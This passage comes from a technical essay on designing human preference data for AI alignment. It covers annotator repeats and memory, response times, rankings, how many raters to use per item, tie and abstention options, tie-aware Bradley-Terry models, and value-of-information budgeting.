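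Existing data rarely have the right structure, even for an average of only about two comparisons. An early Arena dataset contains about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and a user's votes may be on different tasks. The number of contexts also has to grow roughly as 1/Δ² whichever of the better methods the developer uses, so for closely matched models, most of the budget still goes on recruiting people.

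With two labels per user, a developer who trains with DPO can partly correct for differences between users. Shirali and colleagues designed a version of DPO for data in which each comparison comes with another by the same person. It removes the leading error caused by these differences, but some error remains. Even if every type of user labels every pair, the only losses of this kind that find the exact optimal policy use just the pairs on which all types agree.

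### Annotators who remember their first answer

Memory distorts these methods, as it does the estimate of τ. In the extreme case where everyone repeats their first answer, the harmonic estimate equals the result of the first vote multiplied by H_d/β, so it has the same sign as that vote however many repeats the developer buys.

The correction can fail even if only a few people remember and repeat their first answer. In the A/B example, if one person in ten does this, the expected estimate after twelve comparisons is +0.004 instead of −0.001, and the developer switches to the worse policy. After twenty comparisons, about three people in ten would have to repeat their first answer to reverse the sign.

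The developer can make it harder for the annotator to remember earlier answers by spacing out the repeats, mixing them with other comparisons and swapping the order of the replies. When the aim is to compare policies, it is better to sample a new reply from each policy to the same prompt, so that the annotator has no earlier answer to repeat. But the answers then also vary with which replies are sampled, so the developer has to estimate the slope again for this kind of comparison.

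Varying the delay before repeating a question gives a rough check on whether people remember their earlier answers. If they repeat their choices 90% of the time after ten minutes and 70% after a week, some of the early agreement probably came from memory. Real changes of mind would also lower agreement over time, though, so the check can't measure how much was due to memory.

### Response times and rankings of three

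A single answer can provide some of the same information if the developer records how long it took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. In this model, evidence builds up noisily from zero until it reaches a boundary at +b or −b, and the person chooses the corresponding option. The drift v, the average speed and direction of the build-up, equals the difference in utility between the options, so someone with a strong preference tends to answer quickly.

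If we ignore decision times, this model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with a choice probability of σ(2bv). In the A/B example, with b = 1, the drift is 1 for the majority and −2 for the minority. The majority takes 0.76 on average to decide and the minority takes 0.48, so the people who would lose most from the switch answer in about 37% less time, a difference that the vote count doesn't include.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. Multiplying each choice by its weight and averaging the results gives the average utility difference, whatever the mix of people. With b = 1, an answer after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3, and an answer after a full unit gets 0.16. The method needs only one choice from each anonymous person. It also estimates b from the same data, mainly from how rare very fast answers are.

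The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on data from an existing experiment in which people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The method did about as well as a version that was given the true boundary, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value.

Choosing between two payments takes much less reading than choosing between two chatbot replies. A slow answer about replies may mean that the texts were long or that the annotator took a break. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time spent on things other than deciding, and for people with different boundaries, but their main results assume a common boundary. Without an adjustment for different boundaries, a careful annotator who always takes longer would look like someone with weak preferences. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although recording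 them would take almost no effort.

Rankings are another substitute. Chidambaram and colleagues showed in 2025 that comparisons of two replies can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, even with unlimited users, while rankings of three or more can. A ranking contains several choices by the same person, and the pattern of those choices depends on how strong the person's preferences are.

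The A/B example shows this if we add a third policy, C, that each user values halfway between A and B. Suppose users first pick their favourite of the three and then choose between the other two, both times with a slope of 5. A user from the minority produces the ranking A, C, B about 76% of the time. A user from the majority produces B, C, A only 49% of the time, because the majority's smaller gaps in value between policies lead to more mistakes.

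With a ranking, nobody has to answer the same question twice, so memory isn't a problem. OpenAI's participants already provided such data by ranking four replies to each prompt. But the method relies on people using the same rule at both steps. A ranking made in one sitting also can't show whether someone would choose differently next week, and annotators have to read a third reply.

### Another rater or another item

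Suppose now that the developer wants to know the average vote over all prompts and users, with answers again coded as +1 or −1. The developer can collect K answers on each of N items. Let s_b² be the variance between items in their true average answer, and s_w² the variance between answers to the same item. If every answer comes from a different person, the variance of the overall average is

s_b²/N + s_w²/(NK)

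An item costs c_i to prepare and each label costs c_l, so a budget of M pays for N = M/(c_i + K c_l) items. Substituting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

[c_i s_b² + c_l s_w² + K c_l s_b² + c_i s_w²/K] / M

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on K. The first of them grows with K and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when

K = √[(c_i/c_l) × (s_w²/s_b²)]

Extra raters per item are worth buying when items are expensive compared with labels, or when people disagree about the same item more than items differ from each other. The best number of raters per item doesn't depend on the budget, so a developer with ten times as much money should label ten times as many items with the same number of raters per item.

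For example, suppose an expert writes each prompt for $4 and a label costs $1. The variance within items is 0.8 and the variance between items is 0.2. The best number of raters is √(4 × 4) = 4. With a budget of $4,000, the options compare as follows:

| Raters per item | Items | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 667 | 1,333 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.028 |
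| 8 | 333 | 2,667 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 167 | 3,333 | 0.038 |

Two to eight raters per item is nearly as good, so the developer doesn't need precise estimates of the variances. If the prompts were free, for instance if they came from existing chat logs, the formula would give K = 0, which in practice means one rater per item. The $4,000 would then buy one label on each of 4,000 items, with a standard error of 0.016.

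The calculation assumes a different person for every answer, but few projects come close to that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators. Suppose that 0.04 of the within-item variance comes from annotators' lasting habits, such as preferring long replies, and that ten people supply all 2,000 labels in the four-rater design. Their habits then add 0.04/10 = 0.004 to the variance, which raises the standard error from 0.028 to 0.069. With 200 annotators, it would be 0.031. In this case, using more annotators reduces the standard error far more than changing the number of raters per item, even with the same total number of labels.

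### Why studies recommend both one rater and a hundred

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues found in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) that one rating per item gave the most stable rankings. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems, with three translators rating every output. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. They called a ranking stable if a repeat of the study agreed on the direction of every difference that was significant in the first. One rating on each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

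The formula predicts this result. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score and held the total number of ratings fixed, so rating a new document counted the same as rating an old one again. Under that condition, the best number of raters per document is one. Individual documents were also a poor guide to overall quality. Two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.29 on a single English-Chinese document, compared with 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

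Having the same translator rate every system's output for a given document cost less and made more difference. A harsh translator then lowers every system's score equally. In English-German, this made the rankings about twice as stable as assigning outputs without any grouping. Pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies have this advantage automatically.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Based on real datasets, they simulated human ratings of how offensive or toxic a text was, along with two models that predicted those ratings. One model matched the human distribution and the other differed from it slightly. When they measured each model by its distance from the average human rating on each item, collecting up to 100 ratings per item gave more reliable results than spreading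 the same total number of ratings over more items. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between the models.

Here the target is a separate average for every item, and noise in those averages hides the difference between the models. Suppose an item's ratings and each model's predictions for it both have a standard deviation of 1, and the worse model is 0.2 too high. With one rating and one prediction per item, the distance between the average rating and the average prediction is typically 1.13 for the better model and 1.14 for the worse one. With 100 of each per item, the distances are 0.11 and 0.21. If the developer has 2,500 ratings, using 25 items with 100 ratings each instead of 2,500 items with one each increases the gap between the models from about half a standard error to about three.

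The same simulations favoured more items when Homan and colleagues counted how often each model was the closer one. A small change in the scores often leaves the winner of an item unchanged, so precise scores matter less. These results apply only loosely to *Random Is Hard to Beat* and most of the other language-model tests described earlier. Those tests also report a win rate, but their judges compare replies directly, without first estimating a human average for each prompt.

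The studies' different targets explain much of their disagreement, but not all of it. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise by resampling real answers from three datasets. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters judged for safety. D3code has 4,554 texts that people from 21 countries judged for offensiveness. The toxicity dataset has about 108,000 comments with five ratings each. The table shows the best number of raters per item at the smallest total number of ratings that was enough to detect the worse model, with that total in brackets.

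| What the test measures | DICES | D3code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the most common label | 40 (5,000) | 100 (10,000) | 1 (500) |
| Distance from the full spread of labels | 40 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) | 9 (500) |
| How often each model is closer to that spread | 100 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) | 4 (500) |
| Precision on the most common label | 1 (50,000) | 1 (25,000) | 1 (1,000) |

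The third row conflicts with Homan and colleagues' result for wins, possibly because the worse model in this study gave random answers 30% of the time. Such a model can often come closer by luck when each item has only a few ratings, and more ratings make this less likely.

The low numbers for the toxicity data may also be due mostly to the small number of raters. Each comment has only five real ratings, so a simulated panel of 100 repeats the same five opinions many times. When Pandita and colleagues cut the DICES pool to five raters, its results began to look like those for toxicity. A developer who uses old data to plan a new study could therefore conclude that extra raters are useless only because the old study had so few.

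These figures also treat raters on different items as unrelated. When the simulation had the same raters label a batch of toxicity comments, as in the original study, the accuracy test needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500, and the best number of raters for measuring distance from the spread of labels rose from 9 to 20.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth? (2026)* states that the best allocation depends on the objective. It cites a 2026 result by Dorner and Hardt that, for certain binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones when the budget is large enough.

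### Spreading raters evenly or concentrating them

So far every item has had the same number of raters, but a developer could give some items several raters and others none. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, tested this on three collections of conversations in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each turn. They used a limited number of these labels to predict how all three annotators would label the next turn. Spreading the labels evenly gave better predictions than using all three labels on some turns and none on the rest. This held in all 15 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and the difference was significant in 14.

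Diminishing returns probably explain the result. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues predicted one annotator's label from the labels that others had given the same turn. The second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. A first label on an unlabeled turn therefore usually helps more than a third label on another turn.

This evidence is about emotions rather than preferences, and the comparison was with an extreme form of concentration. Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which turns would benefit most from extra labels. Using its predictions to assign the extra labels worked better than spreading them evenly on two of the datasets, but worse on the third, where the model's inputs carried almost no useful information about which turns would benefit.

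Concentrating responses on some items can help much more when each item has its own decision. Suppose a developer has 100 topics and must decide for each one whether users want a new default badly enough to justify the change. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) analyses this kind of problem for a company choosing products. Each item gets a weight, c, which measures how likely its value is to be near the cutoff for its decision. With a large budget, the best share of responses for an item is proportional to √c.

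If ten contested topics have a weight of 1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.04, each contested topic should get five times as many responses as each of the others. The expected loss from wrong decisions is then 58% of what it would be if the responses were spread evenly. If the other 90 topics had no weight, because the developer already knew the answers, that figure would fall to 10%. When all the topics are equally contested, spreading the responses evenly is the best plan.

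The best number of raters can also depend on the budget, although it doesn't in the formula for an overall average. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (Opocher, 2026) studied this with data from an experiment in India that gave cash grants of about $100 to owners of very small businesses. Neighbouring business owners had ranked each other's prospects. Opocher used these rankings, together with age and education, to learn a rule for who should get a grant, and varied the number of rankers per person and the number of people in the sample. In the main calculation, each person in the sample cost $0.75 and each ranking cost another $0.25.

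With a budget of $600, the best plan was two rankings for each of 480 people, which gave profits about 2% higher than a rule learned from 794 people without any rankings. With $1,000 or more, four rankings per person were best. A larger sample improves the rule, but it doesn't correct errors in what is known about the person the rule is applied to. As the budget grows, those errors account for more of the remaining loss, so more of it should go on extra rankers.

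A developer who decides separately for each prompt or user faces the same trade-off, but one who needs a single average doesn't. The exact numbers in Opocher's study are less certain. Only 37 people had five rankers, too few to tell whether a fifth ranker is worth paying for. When a ranking cost more than an additional person, two rankings were best at every budget.

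## Letting annotators abstain or call a tie

Adding raters or items doesn't help when annotators have opinions that the available options don't let them express. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either reply, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%, so voters declined to pick a winner more than a third of the time.

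Developers often discard abstentions and ties. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that annotators for one version of HelpSteer2 could mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but the dataset's creators excluded those pairs before training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares replies by fixed rules instead of asking people. It discards ties and keeps only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

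### Five ways to pick neither reply

| Answer | Likely reason | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Either reply would do | Whether to deploy the cheaper or faster policy |
| Both bad | Neither reply is good enough | Whether to deploy either policy or train a better one |
| Cannot judge | The annotator lacks the knowledge, or the prompt is unclear | Whether to pay a specialist, or have the model ask what the user means |
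| Refusal | The annotator objects to reading or rating the material | Who should label such material, and whether the results represent people who won't |
| Skip | Unknown | Whether to change the screen, the instructions or the pay |

Suppose 100 people compare policies A and B: 20 prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 60 pick neither. If the 60 called a tie, the developer can deploy whichever policy is cheaper. If they rejected both replies, deploying either policy would disappoint most users. If they couldn't judge, the developer has only 40 opinions and should probably hire specialists.

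The non-binary share, α, combines all of these answers. On Arena it is about 36% of votes, well above the threshold for asking for clarification under Saravanan and colleagues' rule. But nearly half of those votes are "both are bad", and a clarifying question helps with a bad reply only if the model misunderstood the request. A developer who wants to act on α should therefore record the reasons separately.

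### What a "none" button costs

Market researchers faced the same choice with conjoint surveys. If respondents can pick "none of these", the manufacturer learns whether they would buy any of the products. But a "none" answer doesn't show which product the respondent likes better, as Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) note in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*.

The standard model treats "none" as one more option, with a value of 0. If the two products are worth R₁ and R₂ relative to buying nothing, then

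P(first) = exp(R₁) / [1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

P(none) = 1 / [1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

With R₁ = −1 and R₂ = −2, 24% of people pick the first product, 9% the second and 67% neither, so only about 100 out of 300 respondents reveal which product they prefer.

Brazell and colleagues studied dual response, a method that gets both kinds of information. Respondents first have to choose a product, and then a second question lets them reject all the products. All 300 respondents now reveal a preference, which reduces the standard error of the estimated gap between the products from 0.23 to 0.13.

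This calculation assumes that people who would have picked "none" compare the products the same way everyone else does. A related assumption is that adding or removing "none" leaves the ratio between the products' shares unchanged, and Brazell and colleagues found little systematic evidence against it in two surveys. They recommend dual response when many people may pick "none" and tastes differ.

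In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a 30% gain in estimation efficiency, measured by Fisher information, so 100 respondents who answer both questions provide as much information as 130 who answer only one. Part of the gain may come from their statistical model, though, because they compared a new model for dual response with a standard model for single answers. They also found that respondents answered the first question based on preference alone and considered their budget only when answering the second.

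### Two questions about each pair of replies

For chatbot replies, the equivalent of "would you buy it?" is "would you use this reply as it is?" Chen and colleagues recommend asking for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability on every comparison. A screen could do this as follows:

1. Which reply is better?
2. Is the reply you picked good enough to use?

An annotator who picks the first reply and then says it isn't acceptable has rejected both, but the developer still learns which one is less bad. The screen also needs a "cannot judge" button before the first question, so that annotators who lack the knowledge don't have to guess, and a way to decline offensive material.

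Ties need different treatment from "both bad" because a person who dislikes both replies may still rank them, but a person who sees no difference can only guess. If the replies are evenly matched and people with no preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose, each answer from a screen with a tie button provides 1/(1 − α) times as much information about the gap between the replies as a forced choice, where α is the share of ties. If a third of people would call a tie, that is 50% more information. This suggests including "no preference" in the answers to the first question and leaving "both bad" for the second. A developer who worries that annotators will overuse the tie button can instead keep the forced choice and then ask annotators whether they would mind getting the other reply.

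The second question is also useful for training. Developers often have a model write several replies and show the user the one with the highest reward score, but an ordinary reward score doesn't show whether that reply is good. Rho and Lee use data in which annotators can reject every reply, so a score above zero means a reply is acceptable for that prompt. In their experiment, the number of unacceptable replies that got through more than doubled when the standard method chose from 32 candidates instead of one. Using the new score as a cutoff reduced these failures by 70%.

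Rho and Lee also warn against deleting rejections to balance a dataset. By their formula, deleting half of them raises every score by log 2, or about 0.69, so a reply with a true score of −0.5 would pass.

### A standard that rises over time

Whether people accept an option depends on the other options they have seen. Hung, Kurz and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis*, found that respondents may not know market prices and instead infer them from the survey. This affected the estimated value of brands but not of other product features.

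People's standards rose on Arena. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For 14 pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. The same voters, identified by network address, became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the trend, but the data contained no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts.

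The ranking held steady in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of votes with a winner. The share of ties didn't change either, so the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. Because Arena asked a single question, it collected fewer rankings as its voters became more demanding, a loss that dual response would have avoided.

If a developer deploys a policy only when people reject both replies less than 20% of the time, the same policy could pass one year and fail the next. To correct for this, the developer can keep some unchanged models in the comparisons and subtract their trend. When Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models, using only votes on pairs of other models, the average monthly rise in the rejection rate fell from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

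### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians worked out how to model ties decades ago. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the main versions to Glenn and David in 1960, Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970. In the Rao-Kupper model, people call a tie unless one reply seems better by more than a threshold t. If Δ is the reward gap, then

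P(first) = σ(Δ − t)

P(second) = σ(−Δ − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(first) − P(second)

With t = 0, nobody calls a tie and the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry. In the example of the user with a presentation tomorrow, the warm reply led the blunt one by 0.8. If t is 0.69, 53% of annotators pick the warm reply, 18% pick the blunt one and 29% call a tie.

Davidson's model instead gives the three answers weights of exp(Δ/2), exp(−Δ/2) and ν, where a larger ν means more ties. The next table shows what a developer would estimate with unlimited data if the true gap is 0.8 and 29% of answers are ties.

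| Treatment of ties | Estimated gap if people follow Rao-Kupper | Estimated gap if people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Use the correct tie model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Force a coin flip | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Delete ties | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that the estimate shrinks under the Rao-Kupper model when annotators have to pick a winner in pairs they consider tied and do so by coin flip. Deleting the ties enlarges the estimate under Rao-Kupper and doesn't change it under Davidson. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side in one of its two methods, which gives the same estimate as coin flips.

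None of these treatments changes which of the two replies ranks higher, but a decision can depend on the size of the gap. If warm replies are worth their extra cost only when the gap exceeds 0.9, a developer who deletes ties from Rao-Kupper annotators will estimate a gap of 1.05 and wrongly switch to them.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) built both tie models into DPO. Liu, Ge and Zhu also trained policies with a tie model, and its advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data. But they had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to judge whether the replies in Anthropic's comparisons were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other 3,553, so the number depended heavily on which model was used.

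Machine judges may generally be a poor source of abstentions. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even though ties included cases where both replies were poor. The judges that Liu, Ge and Zhu used to compare trained policies occasionally refused to assess offensive content, and the researchers excluded those cases, which a developer would need when deciding how a model should handle offensive requests.

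### Ties on easy prompts

A tie between two replies doesn't show that the models behind them are equally good. Chess-style rating systems treat it as evidence that they are, and move the two models' ratings closer together after every tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this approach on three sets of Arena comparisons, in which 30% to 40% of the results were ties. They ran four rating systems with and without the updates for ties, and used the ratings to predict each new result, including ties.

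Ignoring draws improved accuracy by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system. In one case, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of results at random made almost no difference.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts in 3,000 comparisons. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly rarer when it was largest.

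This is compatible with the tie models above if Δ is the gap between two particular replies. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so the gap on that prompt is close to zero even if the models are far apart on harder ones. A developer choosing between the two models learns little from such a tie, and a clarifying question wouldn't help the user either. The developer would do better to ask about harder prompts, as long as the final comparison gives easy prompts their proper weight.

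### What a skipped question can reveal

If annotators tend to skip difficult cases, a skip is evidence that a case is difficult. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, work out how much this evidence is worth to a developer who is training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. If an annotator answers a question with probability r, the information it provides is

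K = rJ + r(1 − r)qqᵀ

J is the information in the label, which the developer gets only if the annotator answers. The second term is the information in whether the annotator answers. The vector q measures how strongly the chance of an answer depends on the unknown quantities. If the annotator almost always answers, or almost never does, r(1 − r) is close to zero and whether they answer provides little information.

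People also skip for reasons unrelated to the classifier. One annotator may skip often, and another may avoid long texts. The developer has to estimate these habits from the same data, so only the part of the second term that habits can't explain counts as information about the classifier. Suppose the classifier has one unknown, with r = 0.8, J = 0.25 and q = 0.5. The label contributes 0.20 and the response contributes 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. If habits can explain three-quarters of the response's contribution, only 0.01 remains. Du and colleagues made the same kind of subtraction for a judge's bias.

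Choosing only the hardest cases can make it impossible to adjust for an annotator's tendency to skip. If every case is equally difficult, the developer can't tell whether an annotator skips because the cases are hard or because that person tends to skip regardless of difficulty. The method therefore needs cases of varying difficulty. It chooses among them with a decision-weighted criterion that counts only errors likely to put items in the wrong category.

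Entropy sampling picks the cases the classifier is least sure about. In simulations where annotators strongly avoided difficult cases, it got answers to only about 20% of its questions and did worse than random selection. After 900 questions, the classifier made 0.63 avoidable errors per 1,000 cases with entropy sampling and 0.33 with random selection. A rule that accounted for the chance of getting an answer lowered the error rate to 0.18, and the full method, which also valued the skips, lowered it to 0.17. Most of the improvement came from avoiding questions that annotators would skip.

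The researchers also tested the method on real abstentions, using annotations from *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026). Ten annotators had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints into product categories and could decline to answer. They answered 97.2% of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 82.7% of the time on the hardest tenth. The table gives the classifier's error rate on new complaints after 300 initial questions plus the number of additional questions shown.

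| How further questions were chosen | 150 | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.0% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Entropy sampling | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Allowing for the chance of an answer | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Full method | 25.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

Entropy sampling had the lowest error at the two smaller budgets, and the full method had the lowest at the two larger ones. At both larger budgets, the full method beat the rule that accounted only for the chance of an answer by a statistically significant margin, but the difference was about a tenth of a percentage point. The two rules also differed in other calculations, so even this gain may not come from the skips.

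The test was more favourable than real annotation because, whenever an annotator answered, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan replaced the answer with the benchmark's correct category. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on the complaints they find difficult, which would reduce the value of asking about them. Preferences usually have no correct category to substitute.

### Abstaining to save effort

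Annotators who are paid per comparison can earn more by pressing "skip" than by reading two long replies. But if the screen forces a choice, they can save just as much effort by picking at random, and the developer can't tell which answers are guesses. In the earlier decision between keeping policy A and switching to B, one label was worth 10 points from careful annotators and 6 if one answer in five was random. If people skip those comparisons instead of guessing, the label is worth 8. In that example, the skip button helps unless people skip more than 40% of comparisons.

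A bigger problem arises when the people who skip differ from those who answer. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) asked 781 Dutch people with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes. Each person answered nine questions with a "none" option and nine without. About 21% chose "none" every time it was available, and people with less education chose it more often. An AI developer who deleted such answers would give more weight to the preferences of more educated users.

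Some of those people probably didn't want any programme. But respondents also chose "none" more often when those nine questions came first, which a settled dislike of the programmes wouldn't explain. Veldwijk and colleagues think people learned from the forced choices, and suggest dual response for that reason. They also cite earlier research in which people opted out to avoid difficult trade-offs. Brazell and colleagues, by contrast, found that "none" depended more on how attractive the products were than on how difficult the choice was. Decisions about health may be harder than most shopping decisions, but Veldwijk and colleagues didn't ask people why they opted out.

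To detect annotators who abstain to save effort, an AI developer can include a few short pairs with an obvious winner. Someone who skips those probably isn't struggling with the choice. The developer can also compare skip rates for long and short replies, though long replies can be harder to judge as well as slower to read. A third option is to require a reason for every abstention, chosen from a list such as "no difference", "I don't know enough" and "I don't want to rate this". This makes skipping slightly slower and separates abstentions that call for different decisions.

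## When repeats and abstentions are worth their cost

Repeats and abstentions both cost money, so the developer must decide which to buy. The following example uses invented numbers to apply the value-of-information calculation to one split vote.

### One split vote, three explanations

Annotators split 50/50 between a brief and a detailed reply to a common kind of request. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that people are wavering (noise), a 25% chance that there are two firm camps, and a 15% chance that people have no real preference. The table shows how much each response loses compared with the ideal one, in points worth $1,000 each.

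| Action | Noise (0.6) | Two camps (0.25) | No preference (0.15) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise | 0 | −40 | −30 | −14.5 |
| Personalise | −20 | 0 | −30 | −16.5 |
| Ask | −10 | −20 | 0 | −11 |

Without more data, the developer should have the model ask users what they want. Asking is the best response only in the least likely case, but it never loses more than 20 points.

Suppose for now that repeats show with certainty whether there are two camps, and that abstentions show with certainty whether people lack a preference.

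- **Repeats.** If there are two camps, the developer personalises and loses nothing. If there aren't, noise becomes 80% likely, and denoising has an expected payoff of −6, against −8 for asking. The average is 0.75 × −6 = −4.5, so repeats are worth 11 − 4.5 = 6.5 points.
- **Abstentions.** If people have no preference, the developer asks and loses nothing. Otherwise denoising is slightly better than asking, and the average is 0.25 × −40 = −10. Abstentions are worth 1 point.
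- **Both.** The developer always picks the ideal response, so the pair is worth the full 11.

Suppose we deduct 3 points for using repeats and 2 for using abstentions. The net values are then 3.5 for repeats alone, −1 for abstentions alone and 6 for both. Abstentions reduce the net value when used alone, but adding them to repeats gains 4.5 points before the 2-point deduction.

Asking protects the developer against two risks, a lack of preference and a split into two camps. If abstentions rule out a lack of preference, there is still a 29% chance of two camps, so denoising is barely better than asking. If repeats have already ruled out two camps, a lack of preference is the only remaining risk in denoising, and abstentions remove it.

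The developer can do slightly better by collecting repeats first and abstentions only if there are no camps. This lowers the average cost from 5 to 4.5 and raises the net value to 6.5. Ghafouri and colleagues argue for the opposite order, in which developers check that answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. That order works almost as well here, with a net value of 6.45, but a developer who evaluated its first check in isolation would decide not to run it.

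Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals complements if each becomes more valuable when the decision-maker has the other. For example, temperature and dew point are each of little use alone for predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. For substitutes, whose value falls as others are added, they show that an efficient method can get at least 63% of the best value achievable within a budget. For complements, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of that value. This is a serious problem with hundreds of signals, but a developer with two or three kinds of data can calculate the value of every combination.

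### Fewer options and less reliable answers

If the developer can't personalise, the best response to two camps is to ask, which loses 20 points. Repeats alone are then worth only 1.5 points, and repeats and abstentions together are worth 6. Neither kind of data is worth collecting alone, but collecting both gives a net gain of 1 point.

If the developer can only denoise, none of the data are useful, because no answer could change what the developer does. Sometimes a single outcome is unavoidable. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of a court that must issue one binding ruling.

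Personalisation may also be possible but not work very well. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies reporting gains and others finding that models without personalisation often do as well or better. If personalising for two camps still lost 15 points, repeats alone would be worth 2.75, not quite enough to justify them, and the pair would be worth 7.25. Kang also proves that, in a model where users share a common set of reward features, learning to personalise efficiently requires users who differ in ways that can change which reply is best, and other differences don't help.

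Real repeats are not perfectly revealing. Suppose they give the right answer about camps 80% of the time, whether or not there are any. After a report of camps, the developer personalises, and after a report of none, the developer denoises:

Personalise: 0.12 × −20 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.03 × −30 = −3.3

Denoise: 0.48 × 0 + 0.05 × −40 + 0.12 × −30 = −5.6

The total is −8.9, so repeats are now worth 2.1 points, less than they cost. They need to be about 84% accurate to cover their cost, and below about 68% they are worth nothing. But 80% accuracy is enough if the developer also buys abstentions and those remain perfectly reliable, because the two together are worth 6.6 points and cost 5.

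### Buying the data in stages

Medical researchers have worked out how to do this kind of buying for clinical trials, which also collect expensive data in batches. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, recalculate the value of continuing each time they analyse the data. With a few additions for preference data, a developer could proceed as follows:

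1. List the actions that are really available and estimate the payoff of each in every case. Leave out any action that the law or a safety rule forbids.
2. Run a small pilot on randomly chosen queries, with both repeats and abstentions.
3. Check which unknowns could switch the action, separately and in combination.
4. Price every combination of data.
5. Work out what perfect information would be worth. If that is less than the cheapest useful batch costs, stop and act.
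6. Otherwise buy the combination with the highest net value, update the probabilities and return to step 5. Stop when no combination is worth its price.

The pilot usually has to collect new data, because old logs like Chatbot Arena's contain almost no repeats. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments and found that more than 99.9% of the combinations of prompt and model pair had only one judgment.

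Suppose the pilot covers 20 close votes, with 50 people judging each pair of replies twice, for a total of 2,000 answers. Fifty repeats per pair measure persistent disagreement, τ, to within about 0.3, which is enough to distinguish firm camps from general wavering but not to detect mild camps. If 12 votes turn out to be noise, 5 come from two camps and 3 reflect no preference, the shares match the probabilities in the example. With only 20 votes, the true share with two camps could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Buying both kinds of data remains the best choice across that range if the ratio of noise to no preference stays the same.

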